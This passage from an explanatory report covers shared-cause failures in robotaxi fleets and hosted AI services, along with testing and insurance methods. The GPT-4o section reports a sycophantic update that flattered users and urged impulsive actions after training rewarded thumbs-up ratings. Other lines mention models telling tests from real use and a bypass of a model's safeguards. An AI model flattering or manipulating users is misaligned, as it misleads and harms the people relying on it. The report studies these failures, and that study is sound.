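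So a car without reliable information about the road should stay where it is. Walker Smith's proposal is compatible with this. He would still have such a car do whatever reduces the risk, but would count the result as a failure of the driving system, so that the company has a reason to fit backup sensors.

A disconnected car is in a different position, because its cameras and steering still work. It can usually drive a few hundred metres to an exit or a lay-by, so the case for stopping it at once seems weak unless it has some other fault. The argument for an immediate stop is that nobody can supervise the car, and Chinese rules emphasise supervision. Shanghai's, for example, require one remote safety officer per car by default and at least one for every three cars, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). Waymo has about one remote operator for every 43 cars. But lack of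 supervision is a reason to end the trip soon, and driving to an exit or a lay-by does that.

Robotaxis that move out of the lane can still obstruct traffic. Tandon and colleagues describe how several pulled over in Austin during severe weather in 2024 and still partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. A lay-by that works for one car may also fill up when several need it at once.

### The permit halt and the new standard

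Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service the day after the outage. In April, Chinese authorities stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles nationwide, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). Companies could not enlarge their fleets, start new tests or enter new cities. Carscoops reported that officials also told eight of the largest companies to inspect themselves, but that existing services outside Wuhan could continue.

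A freeze on growth makes some sense when the harm from a mass stall rises faster than the number of cars, but it did not establish whether the fleets already on the road had the same weakness. The authorisations were in force again by late July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026).

In early August, Apollo Go resumed service in three outlying districts of Wuhan, but not in the crowded centre. Some passengers completed trips, while others in Caidian district waited a long time without getting a car. That month the company updated its terms of service. FintecDaily reported that the terms now list network faults, lost communications, hacking and power failures as known risks, which riders accept when they book. Other drivers, who can get stuck behind a stalled car, have not agreed to those risks.

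China's lasting response is a mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, though work on it began before the outage. Regulators issued the final version on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the June draft, models that already have approval have until August 2028 to comply, according to Internet Info Agency (2026).

Two of its provisions are directly relevant to the Wuhan outage. 凤凰网科技 reported that the June draft required the car's own software to control it sensibly when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, without handing the problem to remote staff. According to 唐's *读懂自动驾驶系统安全新国标* (2026), a Level 4 car that aborts its trip must stop in a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic. This is close to the minimum that Walker Smith proposed in 2022.

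How strictly regulators will apply these rules is uncertain. The law firm Sidley complained in *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) that an earlier draft relied on undefined words such as "reasonable" and "sufficient" and covered Level 4 much more briefly than Level 3. The standard also governs the approval of vehicle models. Simulations, track tests and road tests can show that a model pulls over when it loses its connection, but not whether a hundred of those cars can all find room or whether anyone will answer when a hundred passengers call.

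### Cutting the link to the whole fleet

To find that out, a tester would have to cut the link to every vehicle at once, at the busiest hour, and measure where the cars stop and how long it takes to clear them. The hour determines how many cars are on the road and how much traffic is behind them. The Wuhan outage came to light just before 9 p.m., so a failure during rush hour could have been much worse.

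Most of this can be done without stopping any cars in traffic, and nobody should try it with passengers on a ring road. At a chosen moment in the rush hour, each car's software could calculate where it would stop if the link failed, and record that position while the car drives on. A map of these positions would show which cars would block a lane and which had picked the same lay-by. Trials on a closed course could check that the cars stop where the software predicts. A separate drill could place a hundred emergency calls at once and send the recovery crews to the mapped positions.

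The company should report the time until the last car is clear as well as the average, because the average doesn't show that a passenger waited two hours. One possible benchmark is Shanghai's rule that the operator must send staff to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes. In the example above, ten crews could not come close to meeting that limit for a hundred cars. If 90 of the cars parked themselves safely, the total blocked time would fall from 11,000 minutes to 200, a far larger reduction than the company would get from doubling its crews.

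The test should also cover what happens when the link returns, because cars that all reconnect in the same minute could overload the servers and stall again.

If Carscoops' source is right, however, even a fleet that passed this test would have stopped in Wuhan, because the cars would have received a bad command over a working link. A second trial should therefore leave the link up and send a mistaken stop command to a test fleet, to see how many cars it reaches before a person or a safeguard halts it. Baidu could limit the damage by capping the number of cars that one command can stop, or by programming each car to leave the traffic lane before stopping.

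## Outages, a faulty update and a government order that hit hosted AI models

A chatbot user has only an app or a web page, because the model runs in data centres that the developer owns or rents. A robotaxi, by contrast, still has its driving software on board if it loses its connection.

A message to a hosted model often goes first to a network provider, which filters out attacks and forwards other traffic. The message then reaches a cloud region, a cluster of data centres in one area. The developer's serving software there checks the account, adds standing instructions called the system prompt, and passes the request to a machine that holds a copy of the weights. The reply returns by the same route.

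Developers run many copies of a model, so losing one machine has little effect, but bad weights or a bad system prompt can reach all of the model's users in every region. A bug in the serving software can stop all of one developer's models. A cloud failure takes down whatever runs on that cloud. An Amazon outage in October 2025 disabled a broad range of online services, according to OPB's *Cloudflare outage impacts thousands, disrupts transit systems, ChatGPT, X and more* (2025). A network provider's failure can cut off several competing developers at once.

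*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, reports that over 80% of deployments depend on three developers.

### The oversized file at Cloudflare

Cloudflare is a network provider that serves about a fifth of the world's websites. On 18 November 2025 much of its network stopped working, and the company published a detailed post-mortem, Cloudflare (2025), the same day.

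The trouble started with a machine-learning model that Cloudflare uses to estimate whether each visitor to a website is a person or a bot. The model reads a file that lists the traits, called features, on which it bases the estimate. A database query rebuilds the file every few minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to every machine in its network. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's access permissions. The query then began to return duplicate entries, and the file grew.

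The software on the receiving machines reserved memory for at most 200 features, and about 60 were in use. When a file exceeded the limit, the newer version of that software crashed, and visitors got an error page. The post-mortem describes the file as having doubled in size. Doubling 60 features would give only 120, so the duplication must have been greater, but the company does not explain the difference.

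Cloudflare was updating the database gradually, but this did not confine the fault to a small part of the network, because each file went to every machine, whichever part of the database had produced it. If the query ran on an updated part, all the machines got a bad file, and five minutes later they might all get a good one.

The flickering also made the cause harder to find. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, within minutes of the first errors, but a system that keeps recovering by itself looks more like it is under attack than broken. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's infrastructure, also failed at the same time by coincidence, and some engineers suspected that an attacker was targeting both. The engineers were not confident of the real cause until 13:37. By 14:30 they had replaced the file and most traffic was flowing again. The last services recovered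 at 17:06.

Some customers were still on an older version of the traffic software, which failed at the same time but in a different way. It kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that had chosen to block bots would have turned away many real people.

The Cloudflare outage affected services including ChatGPT and OpenAI's video app Sora, and Claude reportedly had problems too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). Users also reported more problems than usual with Character AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). PC Gamer's *Cloudflare goes down, but a fix is in* reported that Microsoft's Windows Copilot failed along with ChatGPT. The whole outage lasted about five and a half hours, according to SiliconANGLE. None of these accounts gives the downtime for each AI service, but Cloudflare's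 timeline suggests that the worst disruption lasted about three hours.

Nothing suggests that any of the language models was faulty. A business that paid for both ChatGPT and Claude to have a backup could still have lost both on the same morning. To foresee this, it would have needed to know which network providers each one used, and few buyers are likely to ask.

The repair caused a smaller failure. Customers who had been locked out of Cloudflare's control panel all tried to log in again, and the backlog slowed the panel from 14:40 to 15:30.

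Cloudflare has since promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks input from users and to add more switches that turn off a feature across the whole network. The company had a second outage on 5 December, less than three weeks after the first, according to ThousandEyes.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered everyone

A shared failure can also happen while every server is running. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o, the model in ChatGPT, with an updated version, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

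By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reminded him of a good outage post-mortem, except that the incident was a personality bug.

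OpenAI's account describes the checks that the update went through before release.

| Check | What it covered | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good results, but no test for sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide | Nothing that stopped the launch |
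| Expert spot checks | How the model feels to use | Some testers thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to separate groups of users and compares the results. The results were good, but a few experts were uneasy. OpenAI decided to launch and later called that the wrong decision.

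The A/B test was a weak check because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, had together weakened the main reward signal that was holding sycophancy in check. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval, so the test was poorly suited to catching the fault that the training was most likely to cause. Dung and Mai's warning about safeguards that share weaknesses applies here.

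Staff at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this work had led to a test that a new model had to pass.

OpenAI has since said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a launch over problems with personality, reliability or deception, even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to give more weight to expert spot checks. These changes are sensible, though the company acknowledged that its evaluations won't catch everything.

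### What a staged rollout can catch

Developers usually protect themselves against bad updates with a staged rollout. They give the new version to perhaps 1% of users, watch for trouble, extend it to 10% and then to everyone, and return to the old version if something goes wrong. A rollout has an advantage over advance testing because it shows how the model behaves in real use, which Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish from tests.

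The protection depends on how soon a fault becomes apparent. Suppose a company with 500 million users releases an update to 1% of them for one day, to 10% for the next two days, and then to everyone.

| Time until someone notices the fault | Users who have the update by then |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 million |
| 2 days | 50 million |
| 4 days | 500 million |

A crash is apparent within minutes, but the sycophancy in GPT-4o took about three days to become clear, and OpenAI had completed the rollout within two days. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people, but only if someone had been checking for sycophancy. Users in the A/B test already had the new model, and their ratings favoured it.

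Even a slow, staged rollout can miss a fault triggered only by a rare event such as a power cut, or one that appears only at full scale, like the overloaded remote-assistance queue in San Francisco.

Cloudflare's file had the kind of fault that staging catches best, because it crashed the newer software as soon as the machines loaded it. Bot operators keep changing their tactics, so the company sends these files out quickly and could hardly spend days on each one. But loading every new file on a few machines for half a minute before sending it to the rest would probably have prevented most of the outage.

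### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 PM Eastern Time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would disable both models for every customer. The order did not require a full shutdown, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

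The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable's safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities. Accounts differ on how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described a route to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities.

The legal basis is also uncertain. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the department most likely used a type of letter that imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the usual public consultation. It had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the order was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and that it is far from clear that using a model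 remotely counts as an export.

For customers, the effect was the same as a long outage. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The models had been unavailable to most users for nearly 19 days, compared with a few hours for the Cloudflare outage. No server had failed and no update had gone wrong, so a test of the models' reliability on the morning of 12 June would have found nothing unusual.

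The June withdrawal could have done more damage. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few businesses are likely to have depended on it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. A customer whose software could switch to the older Claude Opus 4.8 would have lost some quality but kept working. In the November Cloudflare outage, switching to an older model from the same developer would not have helped if requests to it went through the same network. A second route to the same model might have helped then, but it was useless in June because Anthropic also had to withdraw Fable from Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

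Switching to another American developer would have worked in June, but it may not always. On 26 June, while most customers still had no access to Anthropic's best models, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. The government approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A single policy change could therefore restrict several companies' newest models at once.

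The likelihood of another order depends partly on a "voluntary framework" for advanced models that the administration drew up in August but has not released. Conner (2026) pointed out in October, in *The Many Open Questions*, that it isn't clear which models the framework covers. A hospital or bank that wants to estimate the risk of losing its model to another order has one past case and no published criteria to work from.

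### Fault injection and disaster drills

Engineers can deliberately cause failures instead of waiting for an outage, a practice called fault injection or chaos testing. They choose a measure of normal service, such as the share of requests that get an answer, and predict that it will stay near its usual level if a certain component fails. Then they disable that component, usually for a small part of the traffic, and stop the trial if the damage spreads further than they intended.

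The best-known example is Netflix's Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off randomly chosen servers in the company's live service during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. Because any server may be switched off, Netflix's programmers have to write software that can run without it. But Chaos Monkey causes random, separate failures of single machines, like those of fleet A in the example of the two fleets. Netflix later built a larger version, Chaos Kong, which simulates the loss of an entire cloud region and so is closer to a failure with a shared cause.

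Google's Disaster Recovery Testing programme (DiRT) also tests the staff. Its organisers stage emergencies, such as the loss of a data centre or an office, and check whether the remaining employees can find the right instructions, reach each other and make decisions without the people they usually ask. A similar drill might have shown Cloudflare's engineers how easily they could mistake an internal fault for an attack.

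Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers carry out or require chaos testing, where applicable, before covering a company's AI agents. A company that relies on a hosted model could start by blocking its own access to the model for an hour and counting how many tasks its agents still finish. It could then block all traffic through one network provider to find out whether its backup model uses the same provider. Neither test requires guessing why the model might become unavailable. A company that had rehearsed losing access to Fable 5 would have been better prepared for 12 June, even if nobody there had thought of export controls.

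Finding the fault in Cloudflare's file would have taken more imagination, because someone would have had to think of testing the software with an oversized file that Cloudflare itself had produced. Engineers tend to inject the faults they already worry about. Cloudflare seems to have trusted its own files more than users' input until it promised to check both equally strictly.

Fault injection is also poorly suited to failures like the GPT-4o update. Switching off a server shows how a service handles a model that stops responding, but not how it handles one that responds promptly with bad advice. A tester could swap in a more flattering version of a model to see whether the company's monitoring detects the change, but would first have to think of sycophancy as a possible failure.

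A single company also can't test how other companies will respond to an outage. If it blocks its main model as a test at a quiet time, the backup has plenty of capacity, but in a real outage thousands of other companies would turn to the same backup within minutes.

### How many policies one event would hit

Insurers can absorb many separate losses, because claims from different customers tend to even out over a year. But accumulation, where one event leads to claims on many policies at once, can ruin an insurer. To look for this risk, an insurer records what each customer depends on, supposes that one of those things fails, and adds up the claims.

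Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses that use AI agents for customer service. All the figures here are invented. Each policy pays $10,000 for every day the agent is down, but nothing for an outage shorter than eight hours. In an average year, 1% of the businesses have a two-day outage of their own. The insurer charges each business $1,000 a year, so it collects $1 million.

Of the 1,000 businesses, 400 use a model from developer A, 300 use one from developer B, and the rest use other models. Across these groups, 700 businesses reach their model through the same network provider.

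| Event | Policies affected | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Separate outages in an average year | 10 | $200,000 |
| Network provider down for six hours | 700 | $0 |
| Network provider down for three days | 700 | $21 million |
| Developer A's model withdrawn for 19 days | 400 | $76 million |

In an average year the insurer keeps $800,000 after claims and seems to have priced its policies generously, but one withdrawal as long as the one in June would cost it 76 years of premiums. The six-hour network failure affects more customers than any other event except a longer failure of the same network. The insurer pays nothing for it because it ends before the policies start to pay, so the customers bear the losses. An insurer can therefore consider different events dangerous than its customers or the public would.

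Whether the insurer makes money also depends on how often developer A's model disappears, which the insurer doesn't know. With $800,000 a year to spare, it would break even in the long run if the model disappeared for 19 days about once every 95 years. If that happened once every 20 years, the insurer would lose $3 million a year on average. The accumulation scenario gives the size of the loss but not how often to expect it, and the history of hosted AI models is far too short to provide a reliable estimate.

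Insurers may even miscount the affected policies. Trout and colleagues argue that most insurers' exposure to AI agents is "silent coverage", held in cyber and liability policies that don't mention AI. A business may not know that its booking software relies on developer A, so it can't tell its insurer. Trout and colleagues want insurers to track this exposure across all their policies, and specialist firms to build catastrophe scenarios for failures of single suppliers, among other events. They suggest that, at least for now, insurers exclude losses from failures at the companies that supply the models. That would protect the insurers but leave their customers without cover for events that hit them all at once.

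An accumulation scenario based on outages would also have missed the GPT-4o update, because ChatGPT stayed available. An insurer would need a separate scenario in which one model gives the same harmful advice to the customers of many businesses, and those customers sue. The claims might arrive over several years, and the insurer would have to recognise that they had a common cause.

Drill results could improve the insurer's estimate. If 300 of the insurer's 400 customers that use developer A showed they could switch to developer B within eight hours, the expected claims from a withdrawal would fall from $76 million to $19 million. But each business would have run its drill alone. In a real withdrawal, all 300 would switch on the same day, doubling the number of the insurer's customers that rely on B, while B was also taking on A's other customers. If B's servers could not handle the extra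 load, the 300 businesses already using B would lose their agents too.

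## Searching simulations for rare failures

A drill tests a condition that somebody has already thought of. With a simulator, testers can try millions of conditions that nobody picked in advance and see which ones cause a failure. In the simplest method, called Monte Carlo simulation, they draw conditions at random from a model of how often each occurs, simulate each one and count the failures.

### Why random runs take too long

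If a failure has probability p in each run and the tester makes n runs, the estimate of p has a relative standard error of about 1/√(np). Getting that error down to 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, which means about 100 million runs when p is one in a million. The estimate then has about a two-in-three chance of being within 10% of the true value. For a 95% chance, the tester would need nearly 400 million runs.

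Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, needed about 30 seconds to generate and run each short highway scenario. At that speed, 100 million runs would take one computer 95 years. A company with a thousand computers could finish in five weeks, but would have to start again after every software update. Nothing would go wrong in almost all of those runs, so researchers have looked for ways to steer the simulation towards failure.

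### Adaptive stress testing

One of these methods, adaptive stress testing, searches for the most likely way a system can fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace an older system, TCAS. The study defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

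The simulator contains the aircraft, their sensors, the pilots and the collision-avoidance software. At each time step, a search program chooses a disturbance, which can be any random event the software doesn't control, such as wind. In these experiments the disturbances were the pilots' turns, climbs and changes of speed. A statistical model built from radar records of American airspace gave the probability of each one.

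The search program earns a reward in two parts:

- At each step, it receives log p(x | s), the logarithm of the probability of disturbance x when the simulation is in state s.
- At the end, it receives a large fixed bonus if the aircraft nearly collided. If they didn't, it loses points equal to the distance by which they missed.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough, the program earns the highest total reward by finding the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. Suppose one such sequence needs ten events that each have a probability of 0.5, and another needs nine events at 0.9 and one at 0.0001. Their logarithms sum to about −6.9 and −10.2, so the first sequence earns a higher reward. Before the program has found any failure, the penalty for missing helps by making a near miss score better than a wide one.

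The program learns through a technique called Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates the same encounter thousands of times and stores the sequences of disturbances as a branching tree. At each branching point it follows the branch with the highest value of

Q + c√(ln N / n)

where Q is the average reward of earlier runs through that branch, N is the number of visits to the branching point, n is the number of visits to the branch, and c is a constant. The first term favours branches that have come close to a collision. The second favours branches that the program has neglected. Now and then it adds a new branch. When it reaches the end of the stored tree, it completes the run with random disturbances and updates Q along the whole path.

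Lee and colleagues received ACAS X as a sealed program and could not look inside it, so they searched for failures by choosing the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, which determine the disturbances. Replaying the same seeds reproduces a failure exactly. An outside tester could test a company's driving software the same way without seeing the code.

Researchers searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, running each one 2,000 times, and found near collisions in 18. Plain Monte Carlo simulation found none in the same computing time. The researchers chose starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble and then pushed each encounter towards failure, so the 18% does not estimate how often near collisions normally occur. In a separate random simulation of nearly six million encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision rate of about 1.7 in 10,000.

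Most of the failures had several causes. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to an instruction. That pilot, now below the other aircraft, then began to climb.

A search of 100 encounters with three aircraft found 25 near collisions, some of which are more relevant to fleets. ACAS X units coordinate in pairs, so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. With three aircraft, one may receive contradictory messages from the other two. Normally it stays level while they fly around it, but in some of the near collisions all three received contradictory messages and none moved out of the way. No test with two aircraft could have revealed this. The developers already knew about this fault, which is good evidence that the method finds real ones.

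Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side with the same seeds and rewarded the search when only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 near collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. A robotaxi company could compare its old and new software the same way before an update, looking for conditions in which only the new version fails.

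A search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists. Lee and colleagues could not determine whether the other 82 two-aircraft encounters were safe or the program had missed a path to a collision. The most likely path to a failure can also be a poor guide to the total risk. A path with a probability of one in a million adds less risk than 10,000 paths with a probability of one in 100 million each, which add up to one in 10,000.

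The ranking of failures also depends on the probability model. The simulator left out the early alerts that make pilots aware of nearby traffic, so it made sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft seem more likely than they are.

### Importance sampling

Adaptive stress testing finds failures but doesn't estimate how often to expect them. Importance sampling does. The tester replaces the real distribution of conditions, p, with a distribution q in which dangerous conditions are common, and then corrects for the exaggeration. The estimated probability of failure is

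(1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the set of conditions in run i, and I(xᵢ) is 1 if that run failed and 0 if it didn't. A failure in conditions that q made 500 times too common counts for only 1/500.

Suppose a robotaxi fleet jams only when the power and the mobile network fail on the same day. Each fails on one day in 1,000, independently of the other, so the probability of a jam is one in a million. The tester makes each of them fail on half of the simulated days. Both now fail on a quarter of the days, and the tester corrects for this by giving each jam a weight of 0.002 × 0.002, or 0.000004. A quarter of 0.000004 is one in a million, which matches the true probability. This method needs about 300 runs for a relative standard error of 10%, while plain Monte Carlo needs 100 million.

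However, the result is only as accurate as p. A blackout can also cut power to mobile masts. If the network fails in one blackout out of ten, jams occur on one day in 10,000, but the 300 runs would still give a rate of one in a million, with a small estimated error.

Importance sampling can also miss a whole group of failures. Suppose a software fault jams the fleet on another three days in a million, and the tester didn't think to make that fault more common in the simulation. The 300 runs have less than one chance in 1,000 of including it, so the tester would report a quarter of the true risk. If q made such days rarer than they really are, a single one appearing in the runs could carry an enormous weight and make the estimate jump. An estimate may therefore be stable only because the runs have not yet included the failures that matter most.

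### Subset simulation

Importance sampling requires the tester to know roughly which conditions are dangerous. Subset simulation moves towards failure in stages and needs only a measure of how close each run came to failure.

In this invented example, a mass stall means that at least 400 robotaxis block traffic lanes at once. The tester simulates 1,000 random days and ranks them by the number of robotaxis blocking lanes at once. The worst 100 days each have at least 10, so the probability of 10 or more on a given day is about 0.1.

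The tester starts the next stage from those 100 days and makes small random changes to them, such as a slightly larger outage or slightly fewer remote staff. A changed day stays in the sample only if it still has at least 10 blocked cars, and the procedure rejects some changes that make a day less likely, so that the sample keeps realistic proportions. The result is 1,000 typical bad days. The worst tenth have at least 25 blocked cars and become the starting points for the following stage.

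| Stage | Days simulated | Blocked cars on the worst tenth of days | Probability of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 or more | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 25 or more | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 60 or more | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 120 or more | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 220 or more | 1 in 100,000 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 400 or more | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Six stages, each with a conditional probability of 0.1, give an estimate of 0.1⁶, or one in a million, after about 6,000 runs. This is less precise than the estimate from 100 million random runs, because each stage has a standard error of about 9.5% and the six combine to about 23%. Plain Monte Carlo would still need more than 18 million runs to get its error down to 23%. The true error of the staged estimate is somewhat larger, because the days in later stages come from the same few earlier days and resemble each other.

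A poor measure of closeness to failure can make the method fail. If the tester ranked days by how long remote assistants took to answer, the days would look almost identical in the early stages, because assistants in a queue like the one that overloaded in San Francisco answer promptly until all of them are busy. The share of assistants who are busy would be a better measure, because it rises before the delays begin.

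Subset simulation can also find one kind of failure and miss another. It can reach a large power cut by gradually making a small one worse, but a mistaken command that stops every car has no mild version to start from. The days kept after the first stage might therefore all involve power cuts. The tester could run a separate search for each kind of cause, but would first have to think of the causes.

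### Realism and coverage in generated scenarios

A search can only reach conditions that the simulator can represent. Developers have begun to widen that range with world models, neural networks that generate what a car's sensors would record as it drives. Wayve's *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes one that can create driving video from scratch, continue a recorded scene or edit part of it. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes another that produces new camera images in response to the car's steering and braking, so the software under test can change what happens next, which it can't do in a recorded video.

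In February, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, which generates both camera images and lidar data (distance measurements from laser pulses). It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. Google has since released Genie 4 (Deutscher, 2026). Waymo's engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, add other road users or set the traffic signals. The examples include a tornado, a fire, an elephant and a flooded suburban street.

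Realism and coverage are separate questions. A simulated scene is realistic if the car's software responds to it as it would to the same scene on a real road. A set of scenes has good coverage if it includes most of the conditions in which the car could fail. Waymo's announcement contains impressive videos but no measurements of realism or coverage.

Floods show why the difference matters. On 20 April 2026, about two months after the announcement, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected the water and slowed down, but kept going. The resulting recall covered 3,791 driving systems, all of which had the defect, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. Since the car had recognised the water, a more realistic simulation of a flood might not have helped. The relevant test combined deep water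 with a faster road, and it isn't clear whether Waymo had simulated that. Waymo responded by keeping its cars away from roads likely to flood. In November, flooding in San Francisco stalled several of its cars, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

Other researchers use language models to write the scenarios. In Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), *Teach-to-Crash*, a cheaper model writes instructions for the vehicles around the car under test, and a stronger model gives it new advice when the collision rate stops improving. In simulated highway traffic, 91% of the scenarios ended in a collision, compared with 79% and 64% for two earlier methods. The scenarios also varied more, with a diversity score of 0.547 on a scale from 0 (all scenarios are identical) to 1 (they have nothing in common).

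A collision is more informative if the car could have avoided it. Ghazal and colleagues count one as avoidable if the car had enough room to swerve or stop at some point in the last two seconds. About 60% were avoidable by that test, with 40% in one experimental setup and 80% in the other. They chose the thresholds themselves and describe the measure as weak evidence of a correctable fault. The 91% is also a poor measure of risk on real roads, because the search was designed to cause crashes and did not weight them by how likely the traffic was.

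*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring coverage. A language model turns a description into a formal specification of what each vehicle must do and when. The attacking vehicle plans its move before the car under test has reacted, and the car may respond only once the attack has begun. This prevents the generator from cancelling the attack to keep the car safe. The method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 types of pre-crash situation that the public datasets could express. This measures how many known types the method can reach, though requiring only one scenario per type is a lenient standard.

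*AnchorDrive* (2026) reports results on realism instead. Its vehicles had an off-road rate of 0.02, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for two other generators. Keeping vehicles on the road makes a scenario more believable, but it doesn't make the set of scenarios more complete. Generating a large number of scenarios doesn't either. The pipeline in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) generates thousands of variations from a single crash report, but all of them stay consistent with that crash.

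### From one car to many

Almost all of these tools vary the surroundings of one vehicle. Every scenario in Zeng and colleagues has one attacker and one car under test. Such tests can find faults that a whole fleet shares. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026 because they could enter closed freeway lanes and did not always stay stopped for police hand signals. A simulation with one car and one police officer could have revealed the second fault, but it would not show what happens when every robotaxi has that fault and officers are directing traffic across a blacked-out city.

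Cavaleri and colleagues put several self-driving cars into the same simulation. They show that a car can avoid a vehicle that follows a script but collide with another self-driving car on the same course, because each keeps adjusting to the other. Their search rewards scenarios that make the cars change their plans in many different ways. In tests with up to five cars running Baidu's Apollo software, it found 53 collisions of 14 types, while the rival tool DoppelTest found 30 of 4 types. Cavaleri and colleagues know of no other open-source tool that generates critical scenarios with several self-driving cars. Their largest scenarios had eight cars. Both tools look for collisions and traffic violations, not for blocked roads or overloaded staff.

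Robotics researchers have worked with larger groups. *RoboFACTS* (2026) describes simulated fleets of 5, 10 and 20 robots, but only one robot at a time was faulty. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) records real faults in a fleet of 96 robots. Computing or network problems started 19 of 30 fault incidents and affected more robots than hardware faults did, which suggests that simulations should also include shared services.

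The closest work on whole fleets of cars estimates staffing needs. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) considers a future in which all American cars drive themselves and the authorities immobilise every car in a city. If each car needs five minutes of help once every 397 hours, about 19,000 remote operators working in shifts could support the whole country. Boston alone has about 147,000 vehicles on the road at an average moment. By these figures, the city would normally keep about 31 operators busy, but it would need 147,000 if every car requested help at once. The staffing estimate uses Erlang C, a formula from call centres that assumes callers act independently, which they would not do in a blackout.

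In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) use a model in which requests to operators arrive in large batches. In their main case, a batch comes from one car that sends many possible versions of the next few seconds to many operators. They mention that disasters can also produce batches, so a company could adapt the model by treating all the cars in a blackout as one batch.

Very few published studies examine a whole fleet, and none of them combines a search for rare conditions with a single simulation of the cars, remote staff, network and roads.

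### What a fleet-level search would need

| Variable | In a typical test of one car | In a fleet-level search |
|---|---|---|
| Outage area | One dark traffic signal | Which districts lose power, and for how long |
| Network load | No competing traffic | Capacity that robotaxis share with every phone in the area |
| Number of cars | One, with a few other vehicles | All the robotaxis in the area, and where they are |
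| Remote staff | Always free, or absent | How many are on shift, and how many are helping cars elsewhere |
| Road clearance | The run ends when the car stops | Tow crews, free parking places and traffic that delays the crews |

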